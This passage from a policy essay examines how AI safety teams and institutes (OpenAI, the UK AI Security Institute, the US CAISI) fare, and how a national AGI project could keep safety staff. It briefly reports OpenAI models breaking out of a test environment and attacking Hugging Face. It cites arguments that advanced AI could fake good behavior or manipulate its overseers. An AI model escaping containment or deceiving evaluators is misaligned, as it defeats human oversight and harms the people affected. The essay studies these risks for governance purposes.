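OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff instead of dismissing them, so it did not immediately lose their knowledge. But many of its safety researchers soon left. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told the magazine that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

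Kokotajlo's figure was an estimate from a critic of the company. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these people in about eight months, much faster than contractors' staff left NASA's Florida launch center around the time of the Moon landing. If each member of a five-person team at OpenAI independently had a 16-in-30 chance of staying, the chance that all five stayed was about 4 percent.

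Several of the best-known researchers kept working on the same problems elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, within weeks. He said he would continue the Superalignment mission there, including research on supervising systems that are hard for people to evaluate and on automating alignment research. Schulman joined Anthropic that August. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent system. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

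The field therefore kept their skills. When NASA stopped buying F-1 engines, no rival was developing a similar engine and hiring the people who knew how to build one. In 2024 several organizations were competing for AI safety researchers, and Leike could continue much of his work with new colleagues. Lists of well-known people probably make the move look smoother than it was, since reporters are less likely to follow a junior researcher who changed fields. Such lists are a poor substitute for payroll and tax records like those Tham and colleagues used to follow NIH-funded laboratory staff.

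People who left OpenAI for other employers lost access to its unreleased models and any say over when it released them. Departing employees also had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman said he had not known about that provision, was embarrassed by it and would change it. He added that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. Even without enforcement, the agreements could still discourage former employees from giving warnings.

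### OpenAI's later reorganizations

OpenAI closed or reorganized several more teams over the next two years. In October 2024 it closed a team that had advised it on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, as the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The month before, it had formed a mission alignment team to promote its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later moved that team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

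Achiam said his new role would still serve the same aim (Panda, February 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). The mission alignment team's purpose was much broader than finding hazards, so its closure matters less for safety capacity than the changes that followed.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024 and whose work had included testing models for dangerous capabilities, left after the reorganization. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The change is consistent with Altman and Brockman's 2024 call for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Safety staff who work closely with researchers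 can raise a problem while there is still time to redesign a model. But the safety director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had a similar place in the hierarchy before the Challenger accident, and this did not make managers listen.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the move as part of a restructuring. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

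Much of the disagreement is about what counts as disbanding a team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that neither side disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each cover one subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's main worry was that no single team could now see all the risks together. Jain could in principle, but one executive has less time for this than a dedicated team. The Shuttle program had a similar gap in its hazard analysis before the Columbia accident.

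The change looked worse because it came a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike NASA after the Apollo fire, OpenAI was free to choose its response, and it chose to spread the work across existing teams.

In October 2026, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Their account needs some caution because they were in a dispute with OpenAI. But the effect they described is plausible, since people decide whether to speak up partly by watching what happens to colleagues.

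### From taskforce to institute in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a temporary body. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed an initial £100 million to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, which it modeled on the Vaccine Taskforce. That November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the institute. Its job was to test new models and do basic research on keeping people safe from fast progress in AI.

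Unlike the body it was modelled on, the AI taskforce became a permanent institute within a year, while ministers were still enthusiastic and before anyone could claim that it had finished its work. Its new mission was open-ended because companies kept releasing models that needed testing. The government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

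The institute has done well since then. Now called the AI Security Institute, it says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the government spent this evenly over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise by about 60 percent.

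The institute changed its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that "security" better described its focus on serious risks. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute dropped the word "safety" but still lists research on AI systems that escape human control. Its published research areas include how reliably AI systems behave as intended, how people could control a system that does not, and whether a system could copy itself or evade its operators. The narrower remit kept the subjects closest to Superalignment's, though the list does not show how many people work on each.

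The AI Security Institute has little legal protection. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its remit without a new law. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name at a conference in Munich. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), a junior technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

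So far the institute has relied on political support instead, which has lasted through three prime ministers and a change of governing party. It has also coped with turnover among its leaders. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, which linked its technical work directly to the head of government. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

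The AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has also left that post. Adam Beaumont had been interim director, but by late November the institute had two directors, whose names appear on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The government announced the extra £120 million a month after Leung's change of role, so the institute's funding did not depend on her staying in her old posts. Superalignment, by contrast, closed within days of losing its two leaders. It is too early to say whether so many changes of leadership will harm the institute's research.

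### The American institute's new name and purpose

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the president signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has no power to keep an AI model off the market. For 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, far less than Britain was spending. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test major new models before and after release.

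President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month, when NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss up to 500 recent hires. Such cuts threaten any new federal organization, because most of its staff are new and federal employees usually have fewer protections in their first year or two. Marshall's newest employees were similarly exposed in the layoffs of the late 1960s.

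In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department made it the main government contact for companies that want voluntary testing. It also asked the center to look for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. In July the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center a role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks and called for recruiting leading AI researchers to work there. That autumn the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

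The center survived under a government that had rejected the policy that created it. Its testing skills were useful to officials who cared more about national security and competition with China than about the risks Biden's order had stressed. Los Alamos survived after 1945 for a similar reason, because the government still wanted weapons. A safety body that survives this way may keep its experts but lose some choice over which hazards they study.

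In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the center nor its parent agency had that kind of authority when the institute began.

### Who controls access to the models

An institute can test unreleased models only if their owners share them. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was among only a handful of organizations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said that this had helped to identify risks in advance.

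Three months later, the access stopped temporarily. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

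A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That and the minister's statement in June can both be true if American officials tested the earlier models first and the British received them afterward, but still before release. In September the models were released too soon for the British to receive them beforehand. The institute could still test the models once they were on sale, but its findings could no longer affect the decision to release them.

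The administration reversed its request in October, and American companies could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing The Telegraph. The interruption was short and may have done little harm, but it showed that a foreign government could hold up the institute's most important work with a request to two companies, even though the institute had kept its budget and technical staff. More money could not fix that weakness. A British law giving the institute statutory powers might have strengthened its position, although American companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

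### Pay and movement between employers

Governments usually struggle to pay technical staff as well as AI companies do, and they cannot offer shares. Britain's AI Security Institute tries to narrow the gap by adding a "technical talent allowance" to technical staff's base salaries. It also advertises benefits that a single company would find hard to match, including early access to several companies' models and freedom from pressure to develop products. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. These terms have attracted a sizable research staff, though the institute still has to compete with company offers for each hire.

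Many of the institute's senior people came from those companies. Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A public institute can benefit when experienced people leave a company's safety team, just as Anthropic benefited.

People also leave the institute for other safety jobs. Peter Wallich, formerly its senior AI risk manager, now mentors AI safety researchers in the UK and the US at the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Leung is adding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution to her advisory work. Both continued to share what they had learned in government, though two cases are too few to show what usually happens.

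Companies now help fund some public-sector AI safety work. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the British institute created. OpenAI argued that no single organization could make AGI safe, and that companies should do the research that needs large amounts of computing power and access to their most advanced models. The grant funds the kind of work Superalignment's staff once did, without giving OpenAI direct control over it. But the institute also tests OpenAI's models, and the donation gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

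The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely more heavily on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for their models, while the government is spending £100 million on the lab. The credits can support research that public money would not cover, but the lab cannot use them to pay its scientists.

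## Proposals for a national AGI project, 2024–2026

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes its purpose as "racing to and acquiring" the technology. The commissioners asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a defense rating that would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. They did not mention safety staff or say what should happen to the program once it succeeded.

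They also did not make clear when the program would be finished. Their definition of AGI began with systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, then added that these systems would surpass the smartest people at every task. A model as capable as an ordinary professional might meet the first standard but not the second, so officials could disagree for years about whether the program was over.

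Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, predicted a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected it by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested that the United States could then use part of its lead to make the systems safe, and share the benefits with countries that accepted limits on building their own. This plan deals with other governments and leaves open who would employ the project's safety researchers.

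CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army run a national AGI project. The Army secured the sites and organized the supplies for the original Manhattan Project until a civilian agency took over.

### An Apollo program instead

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree that the United States should lead in AGI but think the commission chose the wrong model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They write that nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associate it with weapons. They also doubt that the United States would win a race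 to build data centers and power plants, since China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

As an alternative, Chessen and Martell propose a public, civilian program like Apollo, with seven objectives. It would spread AI through the economy, develop uses such as personalized education and health care, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, and invest heavily in safety and security research. It would also collect data, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China. They give two main reasons for the safety and security research. Models that may cost $100 billion to train need protection from theft and manipulation, and serious accidents would make people unwilling to use AI.

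Chessen and Martell do not discuss what would happen to their program after AGI. But they reject pursuing AGI only as a "competitive milestone", and several of their objectives have no natural end. For example, people would still need help using AI safely after the first AGI system appeared. Their program would therefore be less likely than the commission's to lose its purpose suddenly, provided that Congress funded all seven objectives and not just the race to AGI. Congress cut Apollo's follow-on programs before the first Moon landing.

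Their account of the cost also obscures how sharply funding would fall after the peak. They write that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each took about 0.4 percent of GDP annually, equivalent to $100 billion today. Each program reached that share only in its peak year, so a planner who read $100 billion as a steady yearly budget would not expect the drop. If Congress reserved 5 percent of such a budget for safety research, as it did for ethics at the genome center, researchers would receive $5 billion in the peak year and much less soon afterward.

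### Objections to racing

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that such a project could not stay hidden because it would need enormous data centers. Rivals would see it as an attempt to gain lasting dominance, and would spy on it, attack its computers and, if that failed, perhaps bomb it. The three expected this threat to deter every major power from racing, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

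On this argument, an AGI project might end in sabotage before it reached its goal. They preferred a strategy of deterring rivals, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and staying competitive in chips and other technology. Governments would have to do all of this indefinitely. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned that people could hardly keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without limits.

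The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, had a more basic objection. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, attacked the commission's recommendation soon after it appeared and called an AGI race a suicide race. He reasoned that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself faster than anyone could control. If he is right, a government may have no time to reorganize its safety staff after the goal is reached.

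These critics and the commission disagree mainly about whether anyone can learn to control such systems before building them. Nobody has shown that this is possible for systems much smarter than people, so the commission assumed an answer to an open question. A government that accepted Tegmark's argument would still need safety institutions, because it would need experts to notice when a company or another country was getting close to building one.

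Gibbons's article, published in September 2026, argues that the nuclear analogy is misdirecting policy. Officials were already using the analogy by then, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons does find it useful on one point. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions. But a bomb does its damage when someone uses it, whereas a released model can do damage later, as many people find malicious uses for it. Much of the safety work would therefore begin when the model is finished.

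### Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed plan for keeping a national project safe. It assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, but takes no position on whether the government should do so. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and proposes seven features that would reduce the danger.

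The most powerful of these is a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would let it approve or forbid the training of larger models and the use of finished ones inside the project. Small, reversible decisions would need a simple majority, and potentially irreversible ones a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this board with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised on the atomic bomb with help from four physicists who were not full members. She also wants the board to have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but can reject.

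The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe and would leave strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two are hard to separate, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk the members accept. Finding members would also be difficult. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

Two teams inside the project would support the board. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each major step. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the people who manage risks, because managers weighing benefits against dangers may skew their estimates. A 1983 report by the National Research Council also distinguished assessing risks from managing them, but it did not recommend separate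 staffs because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify the separation and suggests weekly meetings to keep the teams in contact.

The monitors would also have to track the total risk, because a board that kept no running total could find each decision reasonable on its own. If the board accepted a 1 percent chance of catastrophe at each of four steps for five models in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent.

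Under the pause rules, any member of a technical team, however junior, could have a training run stopped if they feared an imminent danger. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would avoid contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

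A rule that lets individual staff pause the project invites sabotage by someone who wants it to fail. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that longer pauses would need more senior approval, so one person could waste only a short time. She also offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, but she thinks this might be too slow if a system became dangerous within hours.

The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before and after a model's initial training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before it gained new access to data or equipment. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. In the Columbia case, such rules would have required NASA's managers to show that the wing was safe, instead of leaving the engineers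 to prove that it needed checking.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a system that settles disputes as well as reporting them. A three-person panel from outside the objector's chain of command would review the case, and a representative could speak for an employee who wished to stay anonymous. Contractors could also use the system, and new laws would protect employees and contractors from retaliation.

The remaining features are a division to track rivals' progress and prepare for crises, a separate project to develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI, and a plan to govern the use of AI systems as researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that if these systems made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speedup. At a 30-fold speedup, a project with 100 reviewers would need 3,000 for the same coverage, probably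 just as it was nearing its goal.

### What her plan says about the end

Hastings-Woodhouse tells the project's leaders to plan from the beginning for the period after AGI, and warns against "a plan that starts and ends with crossing the AGI finish-line first". She goes further on this than the commission or Chessen and Martell do.

Her advice about that period concerns foreign policy. She says leaders should prepare for threats and sabotage as the project nears completion, and work out how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. If that proves impossible, she says they should turn to diplomacy. The detailed crisis plans cover an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model and an attempted coup, but none covers a project that succeeds and then closes in an orderly way.

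Nowhere in her report does she discuss who would employ the safety staff after the project, who would pay them, or which organization would take over its duties. She urges the project to spend considerable time and resources on safety but does not propose a reserved share. The existing bodies that she names as models or hosts would nevertheless lead to different outcomes:

| Proposed body | Model or host | What might happen when the project ends |
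|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and Nuclear Regulatory Commission | It could continue, if Congress gave it duties beyond the project |
| Internal audit team | Special inspectors general, such as the one for Afghanistan reconstruction | It would probably close, since Congress creates these offices for a single program |
| Risk monitoring team | A team within the project | It would close unless another agency took it over |
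| Treaty verification project | A Department of Energy national laboratory | The laboratory would remain and could keep the staff |
| Intelligence and planning division | An office in the Department of Defense | The department could keep or close it |

The board and the verification project have the best prospects of lasting, because a legal mandate and a permanent employer helped earlier safety bodies survive. Hastings-Woodhouse designed them this way for other reasons. She wants a law behind the board so that its decisions bind the project, and she puts verification outside the core project so that its staff need less secrecy and can work with other countries. The risk monitoring team has neither a legal mandate nor a permanent employer, although it would know the most about how the project's systems could fail.

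A long pause would expose the same gap, because Hastings-Woodhouse's rules let the board keep a project paused but don't give it the money to keep the project's researchers. She thinks pauses are likely, since nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems far beyond today's. Safety researchers would have to do the work that allowed development to resume, while Congress might lose patience with paying for a project that was producing no new models.

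The safety features are just as useful during the project despite these omissions. Her report is about preventing a catastrophe while the government builds AGI, and later staffing matters only if the project succeeds at that. But someone drafting a law from the report would have to add the terms on which the safety bodies continue after the project ends.

### The Genesis Mission

As of December 2026, the closest thing to a national AGI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and 14 other federal agencies take part. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo in a letter to the scientific community. But its stated goal is to use AI for science, not to build AGI.

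*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. That would require growth of about 7 percent a year. Scientists have no agreed way to measure their productivity, so success would be harder to confirm than a Moon landing. The department also published a list of 26 science and technology challenges in February 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported at the time. The Genesis Mission therefore has a target date and many goals, but no single milestone that would end it.

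The Genesis Mission is a $5 billion program funded by several agencies (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). It had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department had received more than 5,000 proposals, the most in its history (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). Some scientists worry that the money comes at the expense of other research, but Zhang writes that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds.

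AI safety has little visible place in this work. In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, including work on fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes, microchips and particle accelerators. None of these studies how AI systems fail. The order that created the mission requires security measures, such as meeting federal cybersecurity standards, but these protect the mission's computers and data, which is a narrower task than finding out whether an AI system is safe. Some of the other projects may study safety, but it is not among the mission's headline aims.

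The mission may still produce trained people who remain after it ends. According to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship program alongside the October awards. The national laboratories and universities doing the research would also continue after the mission, much as universities did after the wartime research office closed. But they would mostly keep scientists who use AI, and few whose job is to find its hazards.

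CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* criticizes the Manhattan Project rhetoric around Genesis. The wartime government owned the bomb it built, whereas Genesis builds a platform with private partners on commercial terms that officials had not yet decided. Those terms also affect safety, because if a company owned the models, government staff might lose access to them when the partnership ended.

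The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the bomb project were to develop talent and fund research consistently, and that China is following them while the United States risks forgetting them. If China does fund research steadily, its researchers would avoid the sudden drop in funding that follows a crash program. The article is about AI research in general, so it is not evidence that China is building up its safety staff.

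### A goal that officials can rename

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, which arguably includes ordinary spam filters. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

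Because of the change, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website says that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it, even though under the order's definition the country has had super intelligence for decades.

This change of vocabulary matters because, in a program that ends when it reaches superintelligence, whoever defines the word helps decide when the funding stops. Officials could declare victory early to claim credit or save money, or keep moving the goal to protect the program. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve the term for systems that have reached or nearly reached a high bar, according to Giella. A law creating an AGI project would need to define that bar and say who decides whether a system has met it.

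### Who should control the AI companies

The debate in 2026 was more about how far the government should control companies already building advanced AI than about starting a new national project. The administration preferred cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration announced an agreement with the industry on the day of the renaming order, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

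Some Republicans also supported government ownership stakes in AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacked their position as hypocrisy. In June, Adam Thierer had argued against both government control and ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

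On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the government should take the companies over, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After readers took this as a call to rescue the companies' owners, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted the government to seize the companies without bailing out their owners.

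Nationalization would put the companies' safety teams on the public payroll, but the government could still cut their jobs, as it cut the jobs of staff who checked its Space Shuttle. Researchers could also leave after a takeover, because federal agencies rarely match AI companies' pay. Those who stayed might gain legal protections that OpenAI's staff lacked when the company dissolved their teams.

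In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and also asked Congress to pause advanced development. Enforcing a ban is never finished, because someone could break it in any year, so the agency would have a continuing reason to employ people who can recognize dangerous systems. If the ban worked, though, those people would have fewer advanced models to learn from.

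## How the end of an AGI program would differ

Advocates of a national AGI project compare it to programs that built a bomb or a spacecraft. AI differs from both, in some ways that favor safety staff and some that don't.

### When the danger comes

Most of Apollo's hazards ended when its astronauts came home. An AGI would become more hazardous after the project ended, as people put more copies to work on more kinds of tasks. Suppose that use of the system doubled every year and the risk of a serious accident per hour of use stayed the same. After five years, annual use and the expected number of serious accidents per year would both be 32 times as high. Each member of a safety staff of constant size would have 32 times as much use to monitor, or about 53 times as much if the staff had shrunk by 40 percent.

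Growing danger is a good reason to expect continued funding. Governments kept paying people to monitor workers in bomb plants after 1945 because the plants were still running, and to monitor Covid vaccines after the emergency because people were still receiving doses.

The Space Shuttle is the main evidence against this. It could kill its crew on any flight, yet the labels "operational" and "mature" each helped justify cuts in safety checking. Each run of successful flights made it easier to argue that fewer people were needed to check the next flight.

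An AGI could inspire similar confidence on weaker evidence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that developers might build a system with dangerous goals without knowing it, because advanced systems will be able to fake good behavior convincingly. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development. O-rings perform the same whether or not engineers are watching, so NASA could at least take its test data at face value. If Barnett and Scher are right, several years without an incident would be little evidence that an AGI was safe.

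Heavy use would also produce many small failures, which the Shuttle could not do with only a few flights a year. Customers would complain about these failures, and someone would have to fix them. Funding for safety assurance therefore looks fairly secure after an AGI project ends. Funding for research on rare and serious failures looks less secure, because years of successful use would make the research seem unnecessary.

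### A milestone without an agreed test

Millions of people watched Apollo succeed on television, but AGI has no comparable test, and prominent forecasters define it differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects one within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His cofounder Shane Legg gives what he calls "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). A project aiming for Legg's minimal version might end well before one that had to pass Hassabis's test.

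Officials could not rely for long on any one benchmark, a standard test of AI models, to decide whether the program had reached its goal. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, opens with the problem that models reach top scores on most new benchmarks within months. Very good benchmarks may last a year or two. Officials would have to keep replacing the test, and each replacement would be a chance to change the goal.

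Models are also much better at some kinds of work than others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people and charts the longest ones that models can complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, an eightfold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

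In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside two companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At those ratios, a model credited with a 40-hour task would manage about an hour of real work. Officials could cite the 40-hour figure to declare victory or the one-hour figure to keep the program open.

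Declaring success early would do the most damage to safety staff, because the program could close while people were still discovering how its systems behaved in use. The nearest precedent is NASA's decision to call the Shuttle operational after four test flights. A late declaration would keep the staff employed, but under a director with a deadline. If nobody ever declared success, the program would come to resemble an open-ended agency. This would suit its safety staff best, although Congress could still cut its funding, as it did with energy research in the 1980s before that research had succeeded.

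Barnett and Scher propose that a national project might do better to aim at one specific strategic capability than at superintelligence, since it could then keep its AI systems less capable and less dangerous. This would make the project safer while it lasted, but it would also be clearer when the project had met its goal, so the budget cliff might come sooner.

They would prefer the project to end in a halt to dangerous AI development. Safety research would then be the main work left, since they think reaching justified confidence in such systems could take decades. They also suggest the world might need a "verification megaproject" to check that every country was complying. Staff trained to recognize dangerous systems could move into that work if the government had kept them together until the halt began.

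### Who would employ the staff

When Apollo's contractors shrank, some rocket chemists moved to water purification. Today, AI safety researchers who lost their jobs could often keep working on the same problems elsewhere, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Companies would still be selling AI after a government project closed, and they can usually pay more than a public agency.

However, the project might eliminate that job market. Barnett and Scher write that a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorized AI development by absorbing friendly AI projects and blocking those of adversaries. If the government had merged the leading companies into its own project, their competing safety teams would no longer exist. Staff leaving at the end would have few places to go until the government broke up the project or let new companies form. A partnership that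 left the companies intact would avoid this, much as wartime research contracts let professors return to their universities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave AGI development with companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies that would sell shares to investors around the world and follow safety rules set by governments. The American government would promise not to nationalize them but could still block unsafe products or halt development until a company met safety standards. Such a company would have no reason to close on reaching AGI, so its safety staff would not face the abrupt end that a goal-defined program does.

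But Bostrom expects profit to influence their employer significantly. He acknowledges that if one company refuses to build a harmful product, a competitor may build it instead. A company's safety staff can make its own products safer, but they have no authority over a competitor's. Governments would still need their own experts to write and enforce the rules, and would have to compete for them with the companies they regulated. Bostrom's single-company version would narrow experts' choice of employers further, because the favored company could buy up its rivals.

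Company jobs would probably keep many people's skills in use without giving the public the same benefit. A researcher who moves from a government project to a company may know as much as before, but the government can no longer ask that person to examine another company's model.

### What secrecy would keep from successors

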